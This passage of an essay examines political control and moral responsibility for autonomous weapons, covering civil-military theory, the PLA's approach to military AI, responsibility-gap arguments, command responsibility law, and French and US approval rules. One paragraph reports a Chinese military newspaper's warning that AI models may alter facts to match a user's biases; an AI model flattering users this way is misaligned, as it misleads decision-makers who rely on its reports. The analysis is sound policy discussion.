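Baker (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, suggests comparing autonomous weapons with mercenaries and military working dogs, which may be better guides than the robots of science fiction. The dog seems closer to the software. An army cannot court-martial a dog, so it chooses the animal carefully, trains and tests it, and holds the handler to account. The mercenary is more like the company that made the weapon, because both respond to money and penalties. A contractor that saves 2 by skipping a safety test, and would lose 10 if the government found out, faces the same calculation as Feaver's officer. Feaver's original model therefore still applies to the people around the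 machine, and there may be more of them to watch than before.

### Whose intentions the software carries out

There is a good argument that machines would strengthen political control. Officers have careers, opinions and loyalties that can affect how they carry out orders. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that the four American services interpret ambiguous policies through their own cultures, so the same policy may mean something different to a marine and an airman. Software has no loyalty to a service and won't delay a mission out of disapproval. If a cabinet forbids strikes within a kilometre of any hospital, a drone with an accurate map and navigation will keep to the limit, even in situations where an angry lieutenant might not.

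Paul Dumouchel, a philosopher then at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, is less enthusiastic about this obedience. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), he argues that a living thing's autonomy has no preset purpose, whereas a machine counts as autonomous when it does by itself what its makers want, and anything else it does is a malfunction.

A drone can do exactly what its makers intended and still do something no minister wanted. Suppose ministers approve drones that return fire "when a patrol comes under attack". Someone has to decide how strong the evidence of an attack must be. Suppose also, for illustration, that a year brings ten real attacks and 1,000 harmless alarms. With a cautious setting, the drones might miss two attacks and fire on one harmless foreign patrol. With a more aggressive setting, they might miss no attacks but fire on fifteen harmless patrols. Any such system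 has a trade-off of this kind. Choosing a setting means weighing the lives of the guards on patrol against foreign lives and the risk of war. That is a political choice, though it may appear in the technical documents only as a confidence threshold.

An officer also has to interpret the same order, and he may interpret it badly, but ministers know that he has discretion and can ask him how he means to use it. They may not know that a threshold exists. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, complain that most American generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, and most software engineers have probably thought about it no more than they have.

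These choices multiply as missions become less clear. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, contrasts an order to destroy any ballistic missile that enters a defined volume of air with an order to help soldiers suppress insurgents hiding among civilians in a city block, capturing them alive whenever possible. The second order leaves somebody far more to decide. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether machines can meet all the principles of mission command, the Western practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them work out how to achieve it.

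Williams objects that public debate concentrates on two moments, the start of hostilities and the attack on a target. He expects autonomous systems to act too fast for rules aimed at those moments, and wants democracies to debate more broadly whether and where such weapons fit their values. A debate that broad could easily fail to reach any particular threshold, but he seems right that many of the important decisions come before either moment.

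Private companies make some of these decisions. Governments have long hired contractors to train troops or maintain equipment. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI companies now also do some of the work of perceiving and interpreting a battlefield, so overseers may have to look beyond weapons, funding and training. When a company's model labels a vehicle as hostile, for example, the company influences any attack that follows.

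A dispute in early 2026 raised the related question of whether a supplier may set its own limits. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the US Department of War believed it needed access without guardrails to the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of domestic mass surveillance and of weapons that would choose on their own whom to kill.

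If elected leaders have a right to be wrong, a supplier should not overrule them through settings hidden in its product. That right doesn't oblige a company to sell them whatever they want, because a supplier is not their subordinate. If the company states its restrictions openly, the government can accept them, buy elsewhere or ask the legislature for a law. It can't make that choice if the restrictions are hidden, or if a hidden setting makes a weapon more aggressive.

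### Fewer people in charge

Dumouchel worries mainly about how obedient weapons affect the armed forces that use them. An order to kill normally passes through several people, any of whom might question or refuse it. Global communications let senior leaders watch an operation from thousands of kilometres away, and remote and autonomous weapons let them act in it directly, without having to deal with subordinates who may be, as he puts it, insubordinate. He therefore expects the power to decide on lethal force to become concentrated at the top.

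Dumouchel therefore rejects the common fear that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. He thinks responsibility moves up the chain of command to people who can accept it without consequences. When an American drone kills a suspected terrorist in a country with which the United States is not at war, the US government often announces the killing itself. The other country could try a captured agent or helicopter pilot, but it cannot try a drone and has little prospect of trying the president. Dumouchel calls this an accountability gap.

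Meanwhile, more people contribute to each attack, even as fewer answer for the deaths it causes. Drones need analysts, radar operators, maintenance crews and often pilots on another continent, and some of these people work for private companies. Dumouchel also thinks that small special forces with powerful weapons make possible "politically silent wars", which many citizens never notice because few of their own soldiers die. He adds that a wide separation between specialists in violence and the rest of the population has never been good for democracy.

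Officers may resist some delegation to machines. Dumouchel reports strong opposition in the US military to using such systems fully autonomously, especially in the air force, which pilots dominate. Many officers doubt that the machines are reliable in combat, but they also seem to want to keep the power to decide. Feaver's model, in which officers value their autonomy, would predict the second motive.

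Much of Dumouchel's evidence comes from remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons. He says the distinction makes little difference to the consequences he describes, but it probably makes a large difference to the concentration of power. A president who can watch a strike live and call it off has close control over a piloted drone. Nobody had that kind of control over the quadcopters in the reported Ukrainian test. With such weapons, power belongs to whoever chose the settings before launch. That could be a head of state, but it could also be a brigade commander or the manufacturer.

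### The Party and its army

China is a useful comparison because its leaders insist on political control of the army but do not face contested elections. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Communist Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is still the Party's army, and only the Central Military Commission of the Party can mobilise it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. This is subjective control in Huntington's sense. Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that many analysts assume the Party lets the PLA run its own military affairs to some degree, so the arrangement may also include a little of Huntington's bargain.

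Autonomous weapons are awkward for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) because the Chinese Communist Party demands absolute control over it. According to Iida (2022), PLA writers expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and human officers share command decisions and unmanned systems do most of the fighting. But Metcalf (2022) writes in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that the operator of an autonomous weapon at some point gives up control to the software, which current PLA doctrine does not allow. He describes the PLA's task of gaining the benefits of autonomy while preserving the Party's control as "squaring the circle."

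One answer is to separate levels of command. The South China Morning Post describes an AI commander whose creators confined it to war games. Drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while authority at headquarters stays with people. Metcalf cites a similar argument from a 2021 column in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Its writer, Hong, argued that the battlefield may be unmanned, but people must control the combat and hold the right to fire. The opposing writer, Liang, expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat.

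Most of this could also appear in a NATO discussion. None of the sources Metcalf covers mentions the Party in connection with the ethics of military AI. He suggests the Party's role may be too obvious to need stating.

A much larger sample shows the same pattern. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase reflects growing interest in the subject. *PLA Daily* defended human command in operational language more than twenty times as often as in the language of Party control. The usual reason it gave was that only a person can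 bear responsibility for war.

These keyword counts come from a newspaper that prints only what officials approve, so they show what the PLA is willing to say in public, not what its officers think. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because arguing for the commander's authority can also be a way to defend officers' standing against political interference.

Xi Jinping has treated actual commanders more harshly. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now been removed or placed under investigation. Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his officers is behind both the purges and the drive for military AI. An agent with no ambitions or faction could well appeal to him. *The PLA and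 Mission Command* similarly finds that Chinese soldiers and their leaders must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making.

Feaver's model shows how this could backfire. Suppose a leader doubles the punishment in the earlier example to 20. An officer who would gain 2 by departing from orders should now obey if the chance of detection is above 0.1. But if frightened subordinates start to falsify their reports and the chance of detection falls from 0.3 to 0.08, the expected punishment is only 1.6, which is less than the officer's gain, so he departs from his orders.

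If officers exaggerate their units' readiness, AI that relies on their reports will exaggerate it too, and its output may look more objective than the reports did. Lim notes that systems that work mainly from sensor data, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed. *PLA Daily* discusses both falsified reports and poor training data, but Lim found no article in his search that connected political pressure to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI would use. He accepts that the point may be unpublishable. The newspaper has, however, warned that AI models may alter facts to match a user's biases, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. A leader who replaces cautious generals with software could therefore still get answers that fit his biases.

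Even if all these systems worked as the Party hopes, China would have political control without democratic legitimacy. Feaver doubted that his model applied where an army does not accept civilians' right to punish it. Baker replied that the model could apply in fragile democracies if outsiders helped punish the army, as when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. The Chinese case suggests that delegation, monitoring and punishment can work without democracy, but only if the army submits to political leaders.

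Feaver's civilians, however, have the right to be wrong because they represent citizens who can vote them out, and Xi cannot claim it on that ground. He might still have authority to fight some wars, as Stalin may have had in 1941. If Denmark and China bought the same drone and gave it the same settings and rules of engagement, an inspector could trace every order from the operator up to the head of government without finding a difference, because the difference is whether citizens can remove the government.

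## What makes control responsible

Tracing every order from an operator up to the head of government would show who had authority over a weapon, but not whether any of those people understood what it was likely to do or had time to stop it.

Suppose targeting software sends an army captain a list of 180 suspected militants, and his brigade commander wants the list cleared within the hour. The captain has 20 seconds for each name. He approves number 47, and a missile kills a family whose son had bought a second-hand phone from a militant. The software is only decision support, since nothing happens without the captain's approval. But causal control, oversight, moral responsibility and accountability, which people often treat as one thing, lie in different places:

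- The captain had causal control, because no missile would have flown if he had rejected the name.
- A legal officer had oversight. She reads a sample of his approvals every Friday and can order changes, but by Friday the family is dead.
- Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, probably lies mostly with the brigade commander, who knew that nobody can check a name in 20 seconds.
- Accountability, in the sense of having to explain the strike and bear the consequences, falls on the captain, because his name is on the form.

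The captain may deserve some blame too, for not refusing to work at that speed. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this kind of failure the most pressing ethical risk of military AI. He fears that commanders will let the systems become a pretext for giving up their own judgement, especially when they believe a faster enemy will beat them if they hesitate.

Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes mixed results on how often people defer to such software and calls it an open empirical question. When Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave members of the public a surveillance task, participants trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but less-trained AI more than less-trained people. Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the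 intelligence than when human analysts had. A captain with a deadline may behave differently from the participants in either study.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In the captain's case there are several people to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, worried about a case in which there is nobody. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

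1. A war can be just in its conduct only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible, because the machine learns from experience and acts on aims they did not give it.
4. The officer is not responsible, because he could not control what the machine chose to do.
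5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, he thinks, their killers treat them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them.

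Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for them. If a shell with an undetectable flaw lands on a farmhouse, few people would conclude that artillery is impermissible. His condition excludes only weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he puts anti-personnel mines among them. This makes the premise more plausible, but it also lets his opponents argue that if an autonomous weapon almost always does what its commander intended, its rare atrocities are like the accident with the flawed shell.

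The third, fourth and fifth premises are also in tension. If the machine's choices really are its own, it begins to look like something people could blame. If they are not, the blame should pass to the people behind it. Sparrow answers that intelligent machines are likely to be too independent for others to answer for them and not enough like people to answer for themselves. In a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), he writes that an officer would then sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

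A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog denies that the grey area exists and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This seems right for current weapons. A drone that compares camera images with a list of target types has no aims of its own, and Sparrow himself thinks that "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions. But software trained on examples can still surprise its engineers, so the fourth premise has some force even when the third is plainly false.

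### Answering for a risk

One reply to Sparrow holds that the officer is responsible because he controls the risk, even though he cannot control whom the machine attacks. For example, an officer might launch a drone over a road that ambulances use, after tests in which it picked a wrong target once in 500 flights. He cannot know whether it will pick a wrong target on this flight, but he could have chosen another road or another weapon, or waited. People similarly hold drunk drivers responsible even though they don't choose which pedestrian they hit.

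One objection is that responsibility for a risk is less than responsibility for an atrocity. If the officer had no better option and a one-in-500 risk was reasonable, he did nothing wrong, and the families of the dead have no one to blame. But Sparrow asks only that the families learn who was responsible and why. An officer who can say that he sent the drone, knew the odds and had good reasons to accept them can tell them most of this.

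The reply is weaker when the officer has been misinformed. If engineers tested the drone only in summer, and in snow it picks a wrong target once in 20 flights, he has taken a risk he never agreed to. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the chain of command can handle such cases because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. The engineers could then answer for the missing winter tests, their superiors for accepting the drone without them, and the officer for the launch.

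Armies may not divide blame so neatly in practice. According to an article summarised by Adam Mickiewicz University, philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and to the incentives that commanders face. Those incentives could easily work against Schulzke's solution, because a colonel who would lose his career over a bad launch has a strong incentive to blame a contractor or a sergeant.

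### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think he overlooks a simple solution. A person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general, for example, might accept responsibility for a fleet of drones before launch. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call accepting responsibility for such unpredictable systems a "moral gambit".

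A signature creates accountability, but it is doubtful that it creates moral responsibility. If a drone destroys a school because of a fault that nobody could have found, the general who signed is like someone who guaranteed a friend's loan and must repay a debt he did not run up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that legal responsibility without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

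But people can judge the decision to sign. A general who accepts responsibility for a system he knows to be badly tested is reckless, and deserves blame for that even if he never learns where the drones went. The prospect of blame may also make him insist on better tests before he signs, but only if being blamed would have consequences for him. Dumouchel feared that responsibility for autonomous weapons would rise to leaders who could accept it without consequences. Such a leader's agreement to take responsibility for whatever the weapons do would mean very little.

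### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the kind of control that would make people responsible. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if a strong enough reason to act differently would have changed what the person did. Someone whose phobia stops him from going outside, even to help a person he knows he should help, may fail the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

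Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines. Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and software to respond reliably to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, including in situations that have not yet come up. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software did well, but researchers discovered that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that hits tanks by relying on a similar incidental cue could have a perfect record and still fail to track what its commander cares about.

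Tracing, their second condition, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Responsibility can be traced to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to make sound decisions when he crashes, but he was able to when he chose to drink. An officer may likewise be responsible for a strike he could no longer stop, provided he understood enough when he launched the weapon.

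The Russian strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station shows how the conditions work, if the Ukrainian findings are correct. If the drone's operators wanted to burn fuel and spare civilians, the drone tracked their reasons only if it would have turned away from its target, a propane tank, when people were standing beside it. No published finding suggests that it would have. The drone also hit the wrong object.

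If the operators wanted to kill civilians, or did not care, the drone tracked their reasons much better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this odd result. They say a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad aims, and a commander who knowingly uses a weapon incapable of obeying the law is plainly culpable. Control of this kind makes it possible to blame the right person, but it does not make the strike legitimate.

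Tracing requires at least one person who both understood how the software could fail and knew that they would be held responsible for the results. The drone's developers may have known how often the software mistook other objects for tanks, but assumed that choosing targets was the army's business. The launch crew may have known that they would be blamed for dead civilians, but overestimated how well the software could tell targets apart. If nobody else was involved, nobody met both requirements, and there was a responsibility gap even though the drone had no mind of its own. An officer who had read the test results and then chosen the petrol station would have met both requirements.

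One person has to meet both requirements because tracing is supposed to prevent harm as well as help people find a culprit. It was not enough that the developers and the crew had the necessary understanding between them. An engineer who knows about a defect but thinks the consequences are somebody else's problem may not report it, and an officer who feels responsible cannot correct a defect he doesn't know about.

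Some lawyers think existing military procedures are enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss one such view, that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps control even if nobody supervises the attack itself. They agree that control can come well before an attack but doubt that procedures guarantee understanding. A rule requiring generals to assess an autonomous weapon before using it does not ensure that they are able to. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the general's staff could deactivate it at once.

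### Could a minister meet the tracing condition?

Tracing requires an understanding of what the system can do and what may follow. A defence minister may know less about autonomous weapons than a general, but she can understand both without reading any code. In the earlier border example, avoiding two missed attacks a year meant firing on fifteen harmless patrols instead of one. A minister who knows those figures, and knows that any of the fifteen could start a war, understands the choice quite well. She also knows that people will blame her for it, at least in a country where she has to face parliament and voters.

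The minister understands how a type of weapon will behave with certain settings in a certain place, but she will not know that a wedding party is due to cross the border on foot on Tuesday night. So she could satisfy the tracing condition for the policy, while someone closer to the border would have to satisfy it for that night's deployment. The narrower the task, the more her understanding covers. She can foresee fairly well what a ship's gun will do to incoming missiles, but hardly at all what a group of drones will do in a city with instructions to find insurgents.

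The minister must also be able to get figures on the system's errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this unreasonably difficult. A pilot who skips his checks can be to blame for a collision even if he could no longer avoid it once in the air. A minister who signs without asking about errors is in a similar position. If she asks and her officials mislead her, responsibility passes to them. Her knowledge can also go out of date, because a software update may change the error rates a month after she signs.

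Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, approaches the problem through collective responsibility. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but allow, under strict conditions, some that a person supervises. A supervisor could spot the wedding party that the minister could not foresee. How to divide such work between levels of command is a matter of institutional design.

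### Command responsibility without a crime

Criminal law can already punish superiors who killed nobody themselves. In 1945 a US military commission convicted Tomoyuki Yamashita, the general who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, of failing to control his troops, who had murdered civilians on an enormous scale. Prosecutors did not prove that he had ordered the murders.

The modern doctrine is called command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible when:

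1. forces under his effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly;
2. he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit those crimes; and
3. he failed to do everything necessary and reasonable within his power to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for prosecution.

The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a crime by someone other than the commander. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which software does not have. If a drone kills surrendering soldiers after an operator launched it in good faith, the operator has committed no crime either. The commander has then failed to prevent something legally closer to an accident, and he has no one to refer for prosecution.

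The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* places the duty to obey the law of war on the people who plan, authorise and execute operations, whatever technology they use. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell fighters from shoppers, commits a crime himself, and prosecutors do not need to prove that a subordinate committed one. The case is harder if the commander never read the test report, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for direct responsibility, and carelessness is usually not enough. His own army might still punish him for neglecting his duty, a much less serious charge than a war crime.

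Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" where weapons escape meaningful human control. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable when these weapons hit the wrong target. Others want to change the law. Shany and Shereshevsky report that Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed a form of command responsibility for autonomous weapons, and that Rebecca Crootof has suggested "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation and does not always require a guilty mind. The family in Zaporizhzhia could then receive money and an official finding without proof of what a Russian officer intended, but they would still need a court that Russia obeyed.

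The Rome Statute sets a standard for ministers that is harder for prosecutors to meet. Unless a civilian superior is effectively acting as a military commander, prosecutors must show that she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, not just that she should have known. This creates a bad incentive for ministers not to ask about a weapon's error rates. Asking gives a minister the understanding that tracing requires, but it also gives prosecutors evidence that makes her easier to convict.

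Voters could still blame a minister whom no court would convict, but some of the main survey research measures support for the weapons rather than blame for leaders. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans that tested three worries about autonomous weapons: accidents, unclear responsibility for bad outcomes, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more prone to error than systems with human operators. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later comparison of the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected opinion similarly in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China. A public that cares about errors may well want someone to answer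 for them, but neither result shows that it would blame the minister rather than the general or the manufacturer.

### The freedom not to shoot

So far the worry has been that a machine will do something wrong and nobody will answer for it. Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even assuming they obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.

They begin with the fact that this law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require it. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but didn't. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held back partly because of the trousers. To him, the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" but was "visibly a fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon that correctly identified him as an enemy combatant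 would have fired.

Shany and Shereshevsky draw two arguments from cases like this. The first concerns human dignity. As long as a person decides, the target can hope to be spared, because that person may decline to kill out of pity, principle or whim, and the attacker is more than part of a mechanism. The second concerns the law itself, which treats permitted violence as a regrettable compromise. If machines attacked every legitimate target they found, armies would always use all the force the law allows, and wars could become much more destructive without anyone breaking the law.

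The strongest argument against requiring human control is that human discretion also kills people. Heller (2023) points out that anyone who counts the soldiers who show compassion must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, compares how well machines and human soldiers can comply with the law. Shany and Shereshevsky cite Trabucco and Heller for the complaint that the debate downplays human limitations. Bo thinks the comparison is flawed and disputes that the machines will be as accurate as claimed.

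A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. In 1,000 encounters, human soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians and spare 10 enemies they could lawfully have shot, while machines wrongly kill 10 civilians and spare no enemies. Using machines would save 20 civilians but kill 10 more enemy soldiers, so there would be fewer deaths overall and fewer wrongful ones. If the human soldiers had spared 50 enemies, using machines would mean 30 more deaths overall, though still fewer civilian deaths. Some of the spared enemies would also go on to kill people. It is very hard to know how often soldiers show such mercy, since they have little reason to report it.

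How much mercy is lost to autonomy also depends on whom the software replaces. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it might hit, so replacing the crew removes little mercy. The pilot of a small drone often sees the target's face, so replacing the pilot removes a real chance that someone will hold fire.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, which they say raises the bar for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them absolutely. They also accept that engineers might build machines that hold fire where the law would let them shoot, though they see few signs that states plan to. Such machines would answer much of their argument about the law. A cabinet could order drones not to attack lone soldiers who are running away, and could enforce that rule more easily on drones than on frightened infantrymen.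 Leaders could then take credit or blame for mercy as a policy, but they could not provide the unplanned kind that Orwell showed.

Their treatment of decision-support software is less convincing. They think their objection does not apply to it, because an operator who defers to a recommendation can still formally refuse. By that standard, the captain with an hour to clear 180 names has exercised the choice that matters, even though he had no time to notice anything about the people on his list that might have moved him to spare them. If human choice is valuable because someone might see a target as a fellow creature, he needs time to consider each person as well as the ability to reject a name.

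Political leaders could authorise an autonomous weapon, limit it strictly, understand its error rates and answer in public for every death, and Shany and Shereshevsky would still object that nobody at the moment of attack was free to hold fire. Either the three conditions leave out something that legitimate force requires, or this freedom is valuable but leaders may give it up when the weapon saves enough lives. The concession about dramatic reductions in suffering points to the second answer. Somebody must then decide how many lives are enough and justify that number to the people on whose behalf the weapon kills.

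## How a command framework ties an autonomous system to political decisions

The French constitution puts the armed forces at the disposal of the president and the government, so these political leaders decide how much killing to leave to machines. In the defence ministry's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), the Defence Ethics Committee argued that the constitution also limits how autonomous a French weapon can be. The armed forces minister appoints the committee, an advisory panel of officers, lawyers, doctors and researchers.

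Under the French constitution, the president is commander-in-chief, the government has the armed forces at its disposal, and the prime minister is responsible for national defence. French lawyers derive from this a principle that the committee's English text calls "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces", which means roughly that nothing may interfere with the government's decision to use force or refrain from using it. In 2014 France's Constitutional Council relied on this principle to explain why the law may restrict some civil rights of serving soldiers. The committee applied it to weapons, reasoning that the government no longer fully has a weapon at its disposal if the weapon can rewrite its own mission.

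The committee therefore distinguished two kinds of system. A fully autonomous lethal system can change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, and can act without a human commander assessing the situation. With a partially autonomous system, a commander assesses the situation and then assigns the machine tasks, which may include identifying and attacking targets, within limits of time and space. Such a system must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders neglecting their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

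Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks in a valley until noon. If the software chooses which tanks to hit, the drone is partially autonomous. If the software can also add fuel trucks to the target list, or continue the attack in the next valley, the drone is fully autonomous. Both drones attack without further human action, so campaigners would call both autonomous weapons. French parliamentarians noted in 2020 that the major military powers, including France, preferred a narrower definition.

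The committee gave four reasons for renouncing fully autonomous systems, as the French government had already done:

1. They would break the chain of command.
2. They would contradict the constitutional principle.
3. Nobody could be sure that they would comply with the law of armed conflict.
4. They would conflict with French soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force.

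The first two reasons would apply even to software that never hit the wrong target, because they concern who decides. The third might disappear as software improves. The committee's example is an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a case that soldiers do not always handle the same way. The fourth is partly a prediction about morale. The committee feared an "identity crisis" in the armed forces but offered no evidence that one would happen.

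France gave up very little by this renunciation. The French military defined fully autonomous systems as ones that did not yet exist, and some experts considered a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person must have programmed it to do so. The committee replied that such weapons were possible in the medium term. It also admitted that commanders might, in exceptional cases, accept the overriding of a weapon's specifications, so it wanted the distinction to rest on technical and organisational safeguards. Nearly all the weapons France might use are permitted, and the important issue for these is how commanders limit them.

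### Limits that the weapon cannot change

Four of the committee's guidelines for partially autonomous weapons describe how this should work:

- Commanders must evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions, and only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.
- For each mission, commanders must set the target, the limits of time and space, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must have no capacity to depart from these without their intervention.
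- In an urgent situation, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new limits.
- No weapon may give another weapon a mission that departs from the original limits unless the chain of command has approved it beforehand.

The word "capacity" in the second guideline is important because the threat of punishment does not deter software, so engineers have to build the boundary into the weapon.

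Without the rule about machines giving each other missions, two drones could each follow their own instructions and together carry out an attack that nobody approved. Suppose an unarmed drone may search a whole province, and an armed drone may attack radars that other drones report to it. The unarmed drone could find a radar 60 kilometres beyond the area where the commander wanted any fighting, and the armed drone could then destroy it.

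Read literally, the first guideline lets only the chain of command cancel a mission, so a drone could not break off an attack when its camera picks up a school bus. The committee probably did not intend this, because elsewhere it recommends devices that abort a manoeuvre and send the machine back to base. Commanders could decide in advance when a weapon should stop itself. It would be sensible to make those conditions broad, since a drone that wrongly holds fire is much less likely to start a war than one that wrongly shoots.

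In 2025 the committee considered military AI more broadly. The resulting French defence ministry *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* accepts that people at lower levels should make decisions when they are best placed to assess the situation, but introduces a requirement to report those decisions to the higher authority. It also calls for commanders and their delegates to be able to adjust how much of a task they automate. For example, a captain facing 40 incoming drones could switch his air defences to automatic without asking, but would have to tell his superiors.

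This rule supports the condition that leaders can revoke what they delegate, because ministers cannot take back authority if they do not know how officers are using it. However, the rule does not say how far up the report must go. A captain has complied once his colonel knows, even if the minister never hears that the air defences over a capital city ran on automatic overnight.

### Two approvals in Washington

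The United States relies more on officials approving weapons before anyone uses them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. With a ship's gun that defends against missiles, for example, an operator may exercise enough judgment by deciding when to turn it on.

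The directive also requires testing to show that a system will complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. This resembles the French rule about limits for each mission, although the French committee said more explicitly that the weapon must be unable to exceed them.

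Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. The under secretaries are political appointees, civilians whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. These officials approve a type of weapon, not its use in a particular operation. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive this review, but not the legal review.

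In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that strongly emphasized speed. It called for a board that could waive non-statutory requirements, and for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", a demand that contributed to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09, and a late-February contract between OpenAI and the department still cited the directive's January 2023 text.

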